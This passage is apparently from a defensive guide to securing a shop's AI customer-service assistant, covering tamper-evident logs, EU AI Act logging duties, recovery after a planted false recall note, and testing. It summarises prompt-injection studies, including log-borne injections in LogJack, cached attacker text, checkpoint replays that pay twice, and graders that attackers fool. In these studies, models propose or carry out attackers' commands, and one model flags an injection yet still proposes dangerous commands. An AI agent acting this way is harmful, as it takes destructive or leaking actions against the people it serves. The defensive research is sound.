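An attacker who gets into the shop's systems may try to change the log. The fingerprints in the refund entry are hashes, which are fixed-length codes that a hash function can compute from any text. The widely used SHA-256 produces 32-byte codes. The same text always produces the same code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts that share one.

Storing a hash beside each entry doesn't protect it, because anyone who edits the entry can recompute the hash. In a hash chain, each hash also covers the previous one:

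*hᵢ = H(eᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁)*

Here *eᵢ* is the entry, *H* is the hash function, ‖ joins two pieces of data, and *h₀* is a fixed starting value. If an attacker changes the third entry from $480 to $48, its contents no longer match *h₃*. If the attacker replaces *h₃* as well, the fourth entry fails the check, because the program computed *h₄* from the old *h₃*. Deleting an entry from the middle or swapping two entries breaks the chain in the same way.

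A hash chain exposes tampering only if the attacker leaves some of the later hashes unchanged. The hash function is public, so someone who controls the whole log can change the third entry and recompute every hash after it. At 48 microseconds an entry, the typical speed of Agent Flight Recorder, rebuilding a million entries would take less than a minute.

The attacker can also delete entries from the end of the log. If they delete the last ten of 1,000 entries, the first 990 still form a valid chain, and nothing in them shows that ten more existed.

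Bindschaedler and colleagues edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries. The hash chain exposed the changes at nine positions but missed them at the last entry, which has no later hash to check it against. Their simulated attacker didn't rebuild the chain. Doing so would have defeated the check at every position.

### Keys, signatures and outside anchors

A secret key makes rebuilding harder. With HMAC, a keyed hash, the program computes a tag for each entry that nobody can produce without the key:

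*tᵢ = HMAC(k, hᵢ)*

Checking a tag requires the same key as creating it, so an auditor who can check the log can also forge it. A digital signature avoids this problem because the program signs with a private key and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

Neither method helps if the attacker takes over the program that holds the key or is the employee who manages the key. To protect older entries, the program can replace an HMAC key after every entry with a hash of that key, *kᵢ₊₁ = H(kᵢ)*, and erase the old one. An attacker who steals the current key can't work out earlier ones, but an auditor who keeps the first key somewhere safe can still check every tag. The attacker can still delete entries from the end of the log undetected, because the tags on the remaining entries stay valid.

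Outside anchoring means the program regularly sends the log's latest hash to a place the attacker can't change. This exposes both rebuilt and shortened logs. If the program sends *h₁₀₀₀* at noon, every later version of the log must have a thousandth entry with that hash. The hash will be different if someone edited an earlier entry and rebuilt the log, and it will be missing if someone cut the log to 990 entries.

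Entries made since the last anchor remain unprotected. If each of the shop's 2,000 daily tickets produces five entries and the program anchors the log every hour, about 400 entries are unprotected just before each anchor, and more at busy times. Anchoring also doesn't check whether entries are true, so an attacker who controls the program can write false entries, and the program will chain and anchor them like any others.

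Where the shop should keep an anchor depends on whom it may need to convince. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. If the parties have agreed on an auditor in advance, a timestamping service or a public register of hashes may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain. They recommend a public blockchain for organisations that can't agree on a neutral party.

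Anchoring 100,000 entries in batches of 100 would cost an estimated $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. The shop would pay about 23 cents a day on the cheaper network. It probably won't need even that, because a storage account that only its outside accountant controls would be enough for most disputes with customers.

Anchoring also exposes an operator who keeps two versions of a log and shows each to a different person. Both versions can be valid chains, but only one matches the anchor. If an attacker deletes the log, the anchor proves that it existed but can't restore it, because an anchor is just a hash. The shop therefore also needs a copy that the assistant's program cannot delete.

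### Proving one entry with a Merkle tree

Suppose the payment provider asks for proof that the shop logged staff member 7's approval at the time. With a chain, the shop would have to supply every entry from the refund to the next anchor, including other customers' data. A million entries of 512 bytes each would come to about half a gigabyte.

A Merkle tree makes the proof much smaller. The program hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. For four entries with hashes *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*:

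*root = H(H(a ‖ b) ‖ H(c ‖ d))*

To prove that the third entry is in the tree, the shop supplies that entry along with *d* and *H(a ‖ b)*. The provider computes *c* from the entry, combines *c* with *d*, combines the result with *H(a ‖ b)*, and compares the final value with the anchored root. The provider never sees the other three entries.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of *N* entries needs log₂ *N* hashes, rounded up. For a million entries, this is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

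Agent Flight Recorder builds a separate tree for each batch of entries and links each root *Mₜ* to the batch before:

*Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)*

The system anchors *Rₜ*, a hash that combines the root of the current batch's tree with the previous hash, *Rₜ₋₁*. With 100 entries in a batch, proving that an entry is in the log takes seven hashes from the tree plus *Rₜ₋₁*, or 256 bytes in total. If somebody deletes a whole batch, the next link in the chain no longer matches.

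### PRISM and Agent Flight Recorder

PRISM, the security layer for OpenClaw, also keeps a tamper-evident log. The two systems suit different purposes.

| | PRISM | Agent Flight Recorder |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Controlling a running agent, with a log for the operator | Producing evidence for disputes |
| Protection of entries | Hash chain and HMAC | Hash chain and Merkle trees |
| Anchors | Periodic, every 10 entries in the test | One for each batch, on a public blockchain |
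| Who can check the log | Whoever holds the HMAC key | Anyone with the entry and its proof |
| Measured cost | Checking 200 entries took 2.9 milliseconds on average, or 5.3 with anchors | Writing an entry typically took 48 microseconds and 512 bytes |

The timings aren't comparable, because Li timed the checking of a finished log and Bindschaedler and colleagues timed the writing of new entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues' system adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes to plain logging, which took 20 microseconds and 272 bytes. They describe the totals, 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, as the amount added. About one entry in a hundred took some 30 milliseconds, because the program had to close a batch and sign an anchor. In practice, it could do this in the background.

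At 10,000 entries a day, the shop would store about 5 megabytes, so storage is no reason to choose the weaker protection. PRISM's design is enough for a company that wants to detect changes to its own log, provided it keeps the key and the anchors away from the machine that runs the agent. If the shop wants its accountant to be able to check the log but not forge it, it could add signatures. It needs Merkle trees only if it expects to show individual entries to outsiders.

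### Entries that are missing from the start

All of these methods protect entries that already exist. In 2025, Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes used a file without recording the access in the audit log, according to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. A hash chain would not have revealed the missing entries, because they were never written to the log.

Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their system doesn't aim to keep a complete log, because it can't record actions that bypass it. The shop can make bypassing harder by giving only the logging program the credentials for refunds, email and the database. A developer who later gives a new tool its own credential would unknowingly make it easier to bypass the log again.

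The program should log a refund's proposal and approval before sending the payment request, then log the result. If it crashes before logging the result, staff will find a proposal without one and can ask the provider whether the payment went through. If the program logged the refund only after paying it, a crash between the two steps would leave a payment with no entry.

The shop also has to decide what the assistant may do when the program can't write to the log. PRISM keeps enforcing its rules even if part of its logging fails. This keeps the agent available, but it could let an attacker disable the log and then act without being recorded. While the log isn't working, the shop can let the assistant answer product questions but block it from issuing refunds, sending emails or changing records. An attacker who disables the log could then delay honest customers' refunds, but couldn't take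 money unseen.

Comparing the log with independent records shows whether this works. Each night, a program can match the 100 or so refunds on the payment provider's statement with entries in the log. Order lookups leave no trace outside the shop, but the database can keep its own list of queries. The shop can also run a harmless test action every day and check that it appears in the log. None of these checks can reveal an unlogged action that leaves no other record. Shah and Kathrotia leave both such unlogged channels and attackers who flood a log with events as open problems.

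### When the log carries an attack

A log contains text from customers, suppliers and strangers, so whoever reads it also reads anything attackers wrote. Companies increasingly use agents to read logs, find the cause of an error and fix it. An attacker may not need access to the system to reach such an agent, because many programs copy a user's input into the log when it causes an error.

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models on 42 logs and error reports from Amazon's cloud, 32 of which contained an attack. The models could read the logs and propose commands, which the test recorded but did not run. Each model went through 160 trials, five for each attack.

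When the prompt invited the models to investigate and fix problems, they proposed the attacker's exact command in anywhere from 0% of trials (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 86.2% (Llama 3.3 70B). When the prompt told them to report their findings and fix nothing, Llama still proposed it in 30.0% of trials, and no other model did so in more than 2%.

With the first prompt, Llama also proposed a dangerous command in 44% of trials with harmless logs, so the attacks did not cause all of the dangerous proposals. Some of the harmless logs described repairs that staff had already finished. A model that treats old log entries as instructions can cause damage without an attacker.

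Models sometimes did something risky even after recognising an attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 pointed out the injection in 72% of trials, yet proposed dangerous commands of its own in 19%. Filters helped little. Google's filter detected none of the 32 attacks, and Microsoft's and an open-source filter detected one each. All three recognised the same texts when they appeared outside a log.

The models date from April 2026 or earlier, and the test let them propose any command, so a newer or more restricted agent would probably do better. An agent that reads the shop's log should have no tools that change anything. It can also work from the fields the program fills in, such as amounts, times and rule versions, without seeing what customers wrote.

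A customer's text can also mislead people who read the log. If the log is plain text, a customer can type a line break and imitate the log's format to create what looks like a separate entry. Storing the customer's words in their own field prevents this.

### What the law requires

*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. Systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, must also log each period of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

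Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop a system or put their name on it, to keep the logs they control for at least six months, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* explains. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both articles allow exceptions under other laws, especially those on personal data.

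None of these duties applies yet. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, moved the date for high-risk uses such as employment, education and credit assessment from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028. Under the text on EUR-Lex, systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, systems for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

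The shop's assistant answers customers and pays refunds, which probably doesn't make it high-risk. It could become high-risk if the shop let it decide who may pay in instalments, since this would involve assessing credit. Even then, Article 12 doesn't require cryptographic protection against tampering, as Bindschaedler and colleagues note. A company could meet the logging duty with a log that its own staff can rewrite.

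Official guidance on agents is recent and not binding. In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) and five other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published advice on adopting agents carefully. The advice covers organisations that operate agents as well as those that build them, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026). Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has a practical guide to record-keeping under the AI Act. AESIA planned to update it after the amendment, so readers may want to check that their copy has the new dates.

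### What to keep, and for how long

A log that stored the whole context of every ticket would duplicate everything the shop tries to protect. If the assistant could read that log, conversations would also stay within its reach past the 90-day limit. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* explains that Microsoft 365's audit log holds metadata about Copilot use but not the prompts, which investigators get through another tool.

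The shop can do the same by keeping fingerprints in the log and the text in a separate store with stricter access. Plain hashes of short texts aren't private, because someone can hash every possible phone number and look for a match. Shah and Kathrotia therefore suggest keyed hashes, which nobody can test this way without the key.

Deleting text from a chained log is awkward, since removing an entry breaks the chain. Encryption offers a way around this. Agent Flight Recorder encrypts each entry's contents with a separate key, so an auditor who is investigating three entries out of a thousand can receive only those three keys. It derives the keys in two steps:

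*batch key = derive(master key, batch number)*

*entry key = derive(batch key, entry number)*

Destroying an entry's key doesn't make the entry permanently unreadable, because the program can derive the key again. The program can also derive the batch key from the master key, so destroying or replacing the batch key, as Bindschaedler and colleagues say the operator must, leaves the contents recoverable as long as the master key exists. The shop would do better to give each ticket its own random key and delete that key when the ticket is due for deletion. The text then becomes unreadable in every backup, and the chain stays valid. Whether this counts as deletion under data protection law depends on the country and on what the remaining metadata reveals.

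Six months is too short for fraud, given that a typical fraud by employees lasted 12 months before anyone noticed. The shop could set these limits:

| Part of the record | How long the shop keeps it | What it loses afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Times, amounts, rules, approvers and fingerprints | Two years | Any record of the action |
| Text of tickets that led to a refund or an address change | Two years | The customer's exact claim |
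| Text that a saved note came from | As long as the note exists | The origin of a false note |
| Text of all other tickets | 90 days | Evidence of attacks that changed nothing at the time |

With 100 refunds and 40 address changes a day, the two-year limit on text applies to at most 140 of the 2,000 tickets, or 7%. The third row follows a rule from Shah and Kathrotia. Without it, a false note could stay in a customer's file after the ticket that explains it is deleted, and staff would have no way to tell who made the claim.

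## Undoing what a hijacked system did

Once the log shows what an attacker did, staff have to reverse as much of it as they can. Suppose the shop relaxes one of its rules and lets the assistant save notes about a product, which the program then loads into every ticket about that product. A customer with a working $80 coffee grinder writes that the manufacturer has recalled it, and the assistant saves this as a note.

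The false note is active for six hours, during which the assistant handles 500 tickets. The model reads the note for the 12 tickets about the grinder. The assistant marks 12 customer records "recalled product", emails nine customers about the recall and issues four refunds of $80, one of them to the customer who made up the recall. The refund program allows these refunds because it requires a photo only for damage claims. Then a staff member looks for the recall in the staff system and can't find it.

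### The order of the work

Staff need to work in a fixed order, because a repair made too early can destroy evidence that a later step needs.

1. Stop the agent, its scheduled jobs and its automatic retries. Cancel any emails and refunds that are still waiting to go out.
2. Revoke the credentials the agent used and end its open sessions. The false note exposed no keys, but staff can't know that yet.
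3. Preserve the evidence. Copy the log, the notes and the tickets to a place the assistant's program can't write to. Withdraw the false note from use without deleting it.
4. Find the first hostile input by working backward from a known bad effect. Here the path runs from a refund to the note, then to the ticket that the note came from. Search for earlier copies of the same claim too.
5. Trace forward to every ticket that read the input and everything those tickets changed. Then look for later tickets that read any of those changes, and repeat until nothing new turns up.
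6. Sort the effects into reversible, compensable and permanent.
7. Repair them, and log each repair.
8. Check the system before restarting it.

Every hour without the assistant leaves about 83 customers waiting. The shop can reduce that number by running a version that has no tools or saved notes and answers general questions from approved articles.

### Effects that can't simply be reversed

| Effect of the false note | Kind | Repair |
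|---|---|---|
| 12 changed customer records | Reversible | Put back the old value, unless someone has changed the record since |
| Four refunds, $320 in total | Compensable | Charge the customer again |
| Nine emails | Permanent | Send a correction |

A compensating action offsets an earlier action that the system can't undo. The idea comes from databases. In *Sagas* (1987), Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting a long transaction into short steps and pairing each with a compensating step. If a step fails, the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order.

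Compensation can't reverse every effect, since a correction won't help a customer who has already thrown the grinder away. A person should also decide what to do about the refunds. The shop can try to recover $80 from the customer who invented the recall, but the other three did nothing wrong, and one of them may have had a faulty grinder. Letting those three keep a total of $240 may cost less than handling the complaints if the shop tried to get it back.

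### Restoring everything or repairing selectively

A snapshot is a copy of the data at one moment, and rollback means returning to an earlier version. If the shop has a snapshot from just before the customer's ticket, restoring it removes the false note and all 12 record changes at once, but also discards the records of the assistant's work on 488 unaffected tickets.

In an average six hours, the shop pays about 25 genuine refunds and changes ten addresses. After a full restore, ten parcels could go to old addresses. The order records would also show no refunds on the 25 orders already refunded, so the check on total refunds would let the assistant refund them again.

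| | Restore everything | Repair selectively |
|---|---|---|
| Unaffected tickets whose work is lost | 488 | 0 |
| Genuine refunds missing from the shop's records | About 25 | 0 |
| Genuine address changes lost | About 10 | 0 |
| False record changes | Removed | Removed |
| False refunds and emails | Remain | Remain until staff compensate for them |
| Staff time | 24 hours, at 3 minutes for each lost ticket | 3 hours, at 15 minutes for each affected ticket |

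Selective repair is clearly better here, but it depends on the log. Each step needs particular fields.

| Task | Log fields | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Find the source | Link from the note to the ticket it came from | One ticket |
| Find who read it | Identifier and version of every item in each context | 12 of 500 tickets |
| Find what followed | Links from each action to its inputs | 12 record changes, nine emails, four refunds |
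| Restore the records | Values before and after, with the time of the change | 12 old values |
| Correct the emails | Recipient and fingerprint of the stored text | Nine corrections |
| Offset the refunds | Amount, order and the payment provider's reference | Four payments to review |
| Avoid repeating a repair | Identifier and result of each repair | One completed repair for each effect |

Without the list of items in each context, staff couldn't tell the 12 tickets from the other 488. Reading all 500 at three minutes each would take 25 hours.

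The links can include too much, because a model may read a note without using it. They can also miss effects outside the system, such as a phone call where a staff member repeated the false recall. Staff must therefore review each of the 12 tickets and ask colleagues what they told customers.

A full restore makes more sense when an attacker has changed the database directly, or when staff can't trust the log. Even then, the shop can load the snapshot into a separate copy of the database and take only the values it needs.

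### Why a retry can pay twice

Suppose the program sends a refund request and loses its connection before the provider responds. If it retries, the customer may get two refunds, and if it doesn't, they may get none. The program can retry safely by sending the same identifier, called an idempotency key, with both requests. If the provider has already received a request with that key, it returns the first result and doesn't pay again.

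This protection fails if the retry carries a different key. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker could cause that. A user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The model makes up a reference for the payment, and the bank pays. The agent then requests a receipt from a service that Bob controls, and the service returns a malformed response that crashes the agent. The agent's framework (the software that runs its loop) restores a checkpoint, which is a copy of the agent's state saved before the payment. The model writes the request again with a new reference, so the bank pays another $500.

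In a test with a simulated bank, the agent paid twice in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one. A model can produce different text even at settings meant to make its output repeatable, so a framework can't assume the model will write the same request twice. Zheng and colleagues surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found none that guaranteed a tool call would take effect exactly once. Users of these frameworks had reported repeated emails, charges and code commits.

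The proposed remedy, also named ACRFence, would record every irreversible call. After a restore, a second model would compare each new call with the record. If the two meant the same thing, the agent would get the old result. If they differed, the system would block the call until someone explicitly started a new branch of the task. Zheng and colleagues haven't built this, and they acknowledge that an attacker might fool the second model.

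The shop can instead have ordinary code create the key from the order number and the claim number, so that every retry of the same refund has the same key, even after a restore. A key based on the order and the amount would be too broad. If a customer claimed separately for two identical broken mugs from one order, the provider would treat the second refund as a repeat of the first.

A restore can also bring back an approval the agent has already used. In another scenario from Zheng and colleagues, an employee gets a manager's approval to delete one customer's data, restores the agent to the moment before the deletion, and uses the approval to delete someone else's. Both attempts succeeded when the server checked only the approval's signature, but failed when the server kept its own list of used approvals. The shop must therefore keep that list outside anything a rollback restores.

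Recording actions in a careful order can't replace these controls. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) built 96 workflows with payments, messages and changes to online resources, then interrupted each one between the action and the agent's record of it. Recovery went wrong in 90 workflows when the agent acted first and in 93 when it recorded the action first. An agent that acts first can repeat the action after the interruption, while one that records first can skip an action it never took.

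The shop avoids this problem by logging an entry before and after each payment, as long as the program checks any missing result with the provider before trying again.

### How a correct rollback can do harm

A rollback can restore every saved value correctly and still leave the agent in a state that never existed. Wu and colleagues demonstrated this with Hermes, an agent that saves copies of its files before changing them. The agent removed malicious code from a software project, and the project then passed a security check. A rollback restored the infected files but kept the record of the passed check, so the agent released the malicious version as verified.

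Researchers identified five ways rollback can go wrong and looked for them in 1,735 runs across five agent systems. In each run, they restored a randomly chosen checkpoint.

| Problem | What it could mean for the shop | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint leaves out something the agent needs | The conversation returns to an earlier point but the notes don't | 67.2% |
| Saved parts come from different moments | A refund shows as checked, but the claim is an older version | 28.2% |
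| The outside world has changed | An address change resumes after the parcel has left | 11.4% |
| The model takes a different path when it runs again | A claim that the assistant refused now gets a refund | 67.7% |
| The agent forgets an action that took effect | A refund that the provider has paid looks unpaid | 2.3% |

These percentages show how often a hazard appeared, not how often an attacker could exploit it. However, Wu and colleagues built attacks from 30 of the findings, and all 30 worked, assuming the agent had loaded malicious instructions for its task. The 2.3% is a poor guide for the shop because most test tasks involved local files or simulated environments, and few took lasting actions through outside services. An assistant that pays refunds and sends emails takes many more of these actions, so it has many more chances to forget one.

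After any restore, the shop's program should discard saved check results and run the checks again on current data, because a check that passed before the restore may no longer apply. This adds work and may block some nearly finished tasks.

### Restoring an agent's memory

Few published designs for agents with lasting memory include a way to undo changes. Ding and colleagues found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works in their survey. The 27 cover three abilities: restoring the agent's own data, backing out of a half-finished task, and reversing an effect on the outside world. Ding and colleagues think the figure almost certainly overstates how many works offer a way to reverse outside effects.

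*ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that restores an agent's own data. The system takes a snapshot of the whole memory each time the agent saves something. An operator can choose a version by its identifier or describe it in ordinary language, for example by asking to undo the update about a trip. After the restore, the agent reads only that version.

Restoring a model's memory to an earlier state worked much better than asking the model to ignore what it had learned since. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, a small Llama model scored 36.1% for answers that matched the earlier state after a restore, and 2.3% when it received only the instruction.

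ChronoMem was unreliable at choosing a version by description. It picked the right one 20.5% of the time on LoCoMo and, on a second benchmark, 33.4% according to the paper's results table or 39.4% according to its text. Staff should use the log to find the exact version. Even restoring the right version removes everything the agent saved afterward. If the shop kept all its notes in one such memory, going back six hours would lose about 100 genuine notes.

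ChronoMem also discards the later versions when it restores an old one, so staff have to copy them first to preserve the evidence. Su and colleagues mention a Google service that keeps a separate history for each memory. That suits the shop better, since staff could withdraw the false recall without changing any other note.

### Deleted text that stays in the cache

A model may still use a hostile passage after a program has deleted it from the conversation. To save time, the software that runs a model can keep a key-value cache, which stores intermediate calculations for text the model has already processed. If an application deletes the passage but continues with the old cache, the model's next output still depends on that passage.

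Zhang and Yang (2026) isolated this effect in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*. An agent read text that named an attacker's address as the recipient of a sensitive document. The application rejected that step and deleted the text. It then gave the model the same final request with either the old cache or one rebuilt from the remaining conversation. The agent sent the document to the attacker in 25 of 63 cases with the old cache, and never with the rebuilt one.

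Of the seven openly available models in the test, two sent the document to the attacker in all nine of their cases, and three never did. The problem also appeared when Zhang and Yang used the rollback feature of LangGraph, a popular agent framework. LangGraph correctly restored the conversation, but it doesn't control the cache, and the document went to the attacker in 25 of 45 cases. An instruction to distrust rejected content reduced the count only to 14 of 45.

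This problem affects applications that keep a session's cache and continue from it. Many servers instead reuse a cached calculation only when the same text appears in the new request, so deleted text has no effect. Zhang and Yang couldn't determine how commercial providers handle their hidden caches. The shop's program sends the whole context with every call, which probably protects it, but staff should still end every session that loaded the false note. If the shop ran its own model, it could rebuild the cache for just those sessions without slowing service for other customers.

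### Holding effects back until the task is complete

Recovery is easier when fewer effects have left the system. A database transaction groups changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. But an agent's task may also involve a mailbox and a payment provider, which a database transaction can't cover. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) extends this all-or-nothing grouping to a whole task.

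1. Cordon makes the agent's changes in a private copy of its files. The agent sees these changes, but nobody else does.
2. It holds emails and other outgoing actions in an outbox.
3. It records which earlier results influenced each change and message.
4. It checks all of this together, then either releases everything or discards it.

The combined check can catch problems that don't show up in any single step. For example, an agent might read an error log that contains a secret key, summarise the log and send the summary to a team chat. Each action looks reasonable on its own, but together they leak the key.

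Chen and colleagues tested 45 risky workflows, and an agent without protection completed the harmful action in every one. Methods adapted from existing defences stopped 14 in time, detected five too late and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers built the workflows around the kinds of risk Cordon checks for, so its perfect score doesn't show how it would handle unfamiliar attacks. When a person approved every request, tasks took 31.4 seconds on average, up from 25.6.

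Cordon can also discard a failed task completely. In 15 trials of failed file edits, it left no unwanted changes, and the agent could continue every time. A standard restore command in Git, a tool that tracks versions of files, left a median of 73 differences because it ignored files Git wasn't tracking. Adding a cleanup command let the agent continue in 12 trials, but Git still didn't restore changed file permissions. A rollback tool has to cover everything the agent can change, which may be more than the tool normally tracks.

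*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) treats each action according to whether the system can undo it. Suppose an agent reserves a hotel, a flight and a car, then emails a confirmation. Atomix makes the reservations immediately because it can cancel them, but holds the email. If the flight booking fails, it cancels the other reservations in reverse order and discards the email. It also waits to finalise a task until no earlier work on the same booking can still arrive.

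To test this, the researchers made tool calls fail 30% of the time during 30 online-shop tasks, which is far more often than in normal use. They also set up 500 attempts to send an email from a task that the system should have cancelled.

| Method | Shop tasks completed cleanly, of 30 | Unwanted emails sent, of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 2 or fewer | 500 |
| Compensation after a failure | 2 or fewer | 400 |
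| Restoring a checkpoint and trying again | 16 | 200 |
| Atomix | 17 | 0 |

Atomix was barely better than restoring a checkpoint on the shop tasks. It did better with emails, which compensation can't unsend. All the methods delivered the 500 emails that customers were supposed to get, and Atomix sent no unwanted ones. Two other designs also sent none, though they needed more code for each tool. Atomix's protection depends on labelling tools correctly. When the researchers labelled email as reversible, it sent 300 unwanted emails.

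These systems might not have stopped the false recall, because the refund, the record change and the email were consistent and no step failed. Mohammadi and colleagues leave it to other software to judge whether an action makes sense. Cordon forbids using untrusted text to justify a sensitive change, but this rule helps only if the note is still labeled "customer's claim".

A time delay would give staff a chance to notice. If the nine emails and four refunds were spread evenly over the six hours, a one-hour delay would have let staff cancel one or two emails and probably one refund. A one-day delay would have saved all $320. Customers already expect to wait a few days for a card refund, so the shop could delay refunds by a day without much inconvenience. It can't delay replies that long, because customers would write again or phone.

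### Checking before restarting

Deleting the false note doesn't fix the weakness that let it cause refunds. Before restarting, the shop should restore the rule it relaxed and require that any recall be listed in the staff system. It should also issue new credentials and confirm that the old ones no longer work.

Staff can then run the 12 affected tickets on a separate copy with test versions of the tools. The assistant should no longer mention the recall, and the refund program should reject any refund that relies on it. A fix can pass on these 12 tickets and fail on a slightly different claim, so staff need new examples too. In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, Lonkar (2026) proposes testing a change on cases that nobody used to develop it, checking that existing abilities haven't suffered, and then releasing it to a small share of users. The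 proposal is theoretical, and Lonkar hasn't tried it on a working agent, but the shop can apply it without the mathematics. For example, the shop could include genuine recalls in the test to check that the new rule doesn't block them.

The assistant could restart with 5% of tickets, about 100 a day, while staff approve all of its refunds and record changes. Staff would handle the rest or leave them to the version without tools, so each day of this trial would take a lot of staff time. A three-hour shutdown would leave about 250 tickets waiting, and some of them may repeat the false recall. Before the assistant reads these tickets, staff should search them for mentions of the recall and read any from the customer who invented it.

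## Testing whether the protections hold

The shop can test its everyday protections on a separate copy of the assistant, with invented customers, a test payment provider and a mail server that delivers nothing. Staff attack the copy and then check what changed.

### What counts as a pass

Two people who look at the same test should agree on whether the system passed, so each pass condition needs to depend on an effect that staff can check outside the model.

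| What the shop protects | Pass condition | Where staff look |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | No unauthorised call ran | Test payment provider, mail server, database |
| History and user data | No planted secret left | Every outgoing message and web request |
| Memory and documents | No hostile entry stayed in use | Notes and articles, then the outcome of a later ticket |
| Records and logs | Every action appears in the log with the right values | The log, compared with the other systems' own records |
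| Recovery | A rehearsed repair restored the right state | The repaired data, compared with a list of planted and genuine changes |

For the recovery test, one person plants a false note, lets the copy work through a day of tickets, and lists every false and genuine change. Colleagues then repair the data without seeing the list. They pass if the false changes are gone, the genuine ones remain and no refund went out twice.

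Staff should score each condition separately, because blocking an attack and recording it are separate tasks. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) does this for programs that check agents' tool calls. Liu's simulated tools write every change and delivery to a ledger, and an attack counts as prevented only if the forbidden effect is absent from the ledger. Liu scores the audit log separately and doesn't count entries from earlier, legitimate calls. To test a reused approval, Liu lets the genuine first action through and checks whether the second attempt adds another effect.

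Liu sends the malicious calls from a script instead of waiting for a model to propose them. Two separately written checking programs blocked all 18 attacks and completed all 25 legitimate tasks. Liu wrote both programs and chose the cases, so the perfect scores are weak evidence of how the programs would handle attacks nobody foresaw. Liu also removed individual checks to see what each one contributed, which is a more useful idea for the shop. If a test still passes after staff switch off the check it is meant to exercise, something else is stopping the attack, or the test is broken.

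The scripted calls matter because a live model may never attempt the attack. In Liu's test with a DeepSeek model on 24 AgentDojo tasks, the unprotected agent reached the attacker's goal only four times, so even a checking program that did nothing would have looked fairly effective.

### Why the model's wording is poor evidence

Checking what the program did is more reliable than counting refusals in the assistant's replies, though counting is easier. The assistant can write that it cannot approve a refund after the program has already paid one, or promise a refund that the program then blocks. In the tests with hostile logs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often pointed out an injection and still proposed dangerous commands of its own.

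Grading the replies with a second model is faster, but the grader can be manipulated too. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) warn of this in *The Attacker Moves Second*, and add that an automated attacker can learn to get high scores from the grader even when its attacks fail. They checked their own successful attacks by hand.

Some harms appear only in the text of a reply, such as wrong advice about cleaning a coffee machine. To catch them, staff have to compare the reply with the approved article.

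### Planted secrets in AgentSecBench

A tester can make leaks easier to spot by planting a unique string, often called a canary, and searching the output for it. *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) has three tests built this way. In the first, a document contains an instruction to output a marker. In the second, the context includes a different client's record with a secret code. In the third, a tool result contains an instruction to take a forbidden action.

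Each test has eight tasks, and each task has a matching version without the attack. Alpay and Alpay ran both versions on two small Qwen3 models with six levels of protection, for a total of 576 runs, half of them with attacks. The table gives the number of successful attacks.

| Protection | Hidden instruction, of 16 | Other client's secret, of 16 | Forbidden action, of 16 | Total, of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
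| None | 0 | 3 | 15 | 18 |
| Markers around untrusted text | 1 | 9 | 11 | 21 |
| Filter for suspicious lines | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Removal of other clients' secrets | 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Removal of forbidden actions | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Filter, removal and markers together | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The hidden-instruction column is almost no help in judging the protections, because the models ignored the instruction even without them. The other two columns show that removing clients' secrets did nothing to stop forbidden actions, and that markers alone left the secret visible to the model, which revealed it more often than before.

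The combined protection deletes the secret and the forbidden action before the model reads the text, so the model could fail only by inventing the same string. As with the approval check in NetInjectBench, the finding of zero failures mostly confirms that the code works as its developers intended. It doesn't show what happens when the code fails to recognise a secret.

The tests also look only for exact strings, so they miss a secret that the model paraphrases or encodes. A search for Ayush Paul's full name, for example, would have missed the attack that spelled it out one letter at a time. The attacks don't adapt to the protection, and the tests never execute the actions the models propose. The shop can avoid some of these gaps by checking destinations as well as content, and failing any request to an unapproved address, whatever it contains.

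### What a run of zeros can prove

Suppose each attack succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* attacks all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean test leaves plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n*

If no attack succeeds in 300 trials, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is about 1%. If the true rate were any higher, 300 trials without a success would happen less than 5% of the time. For 48 trials, as in AgentSecBench, the bound is 6%.

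If each try succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker who makes *k* independent tries succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. When *p* is 1%, 100 tries give a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A product can therefore pass 300 tests without a failure and still be more likely than not to be breached by an attacker who keeps trying.

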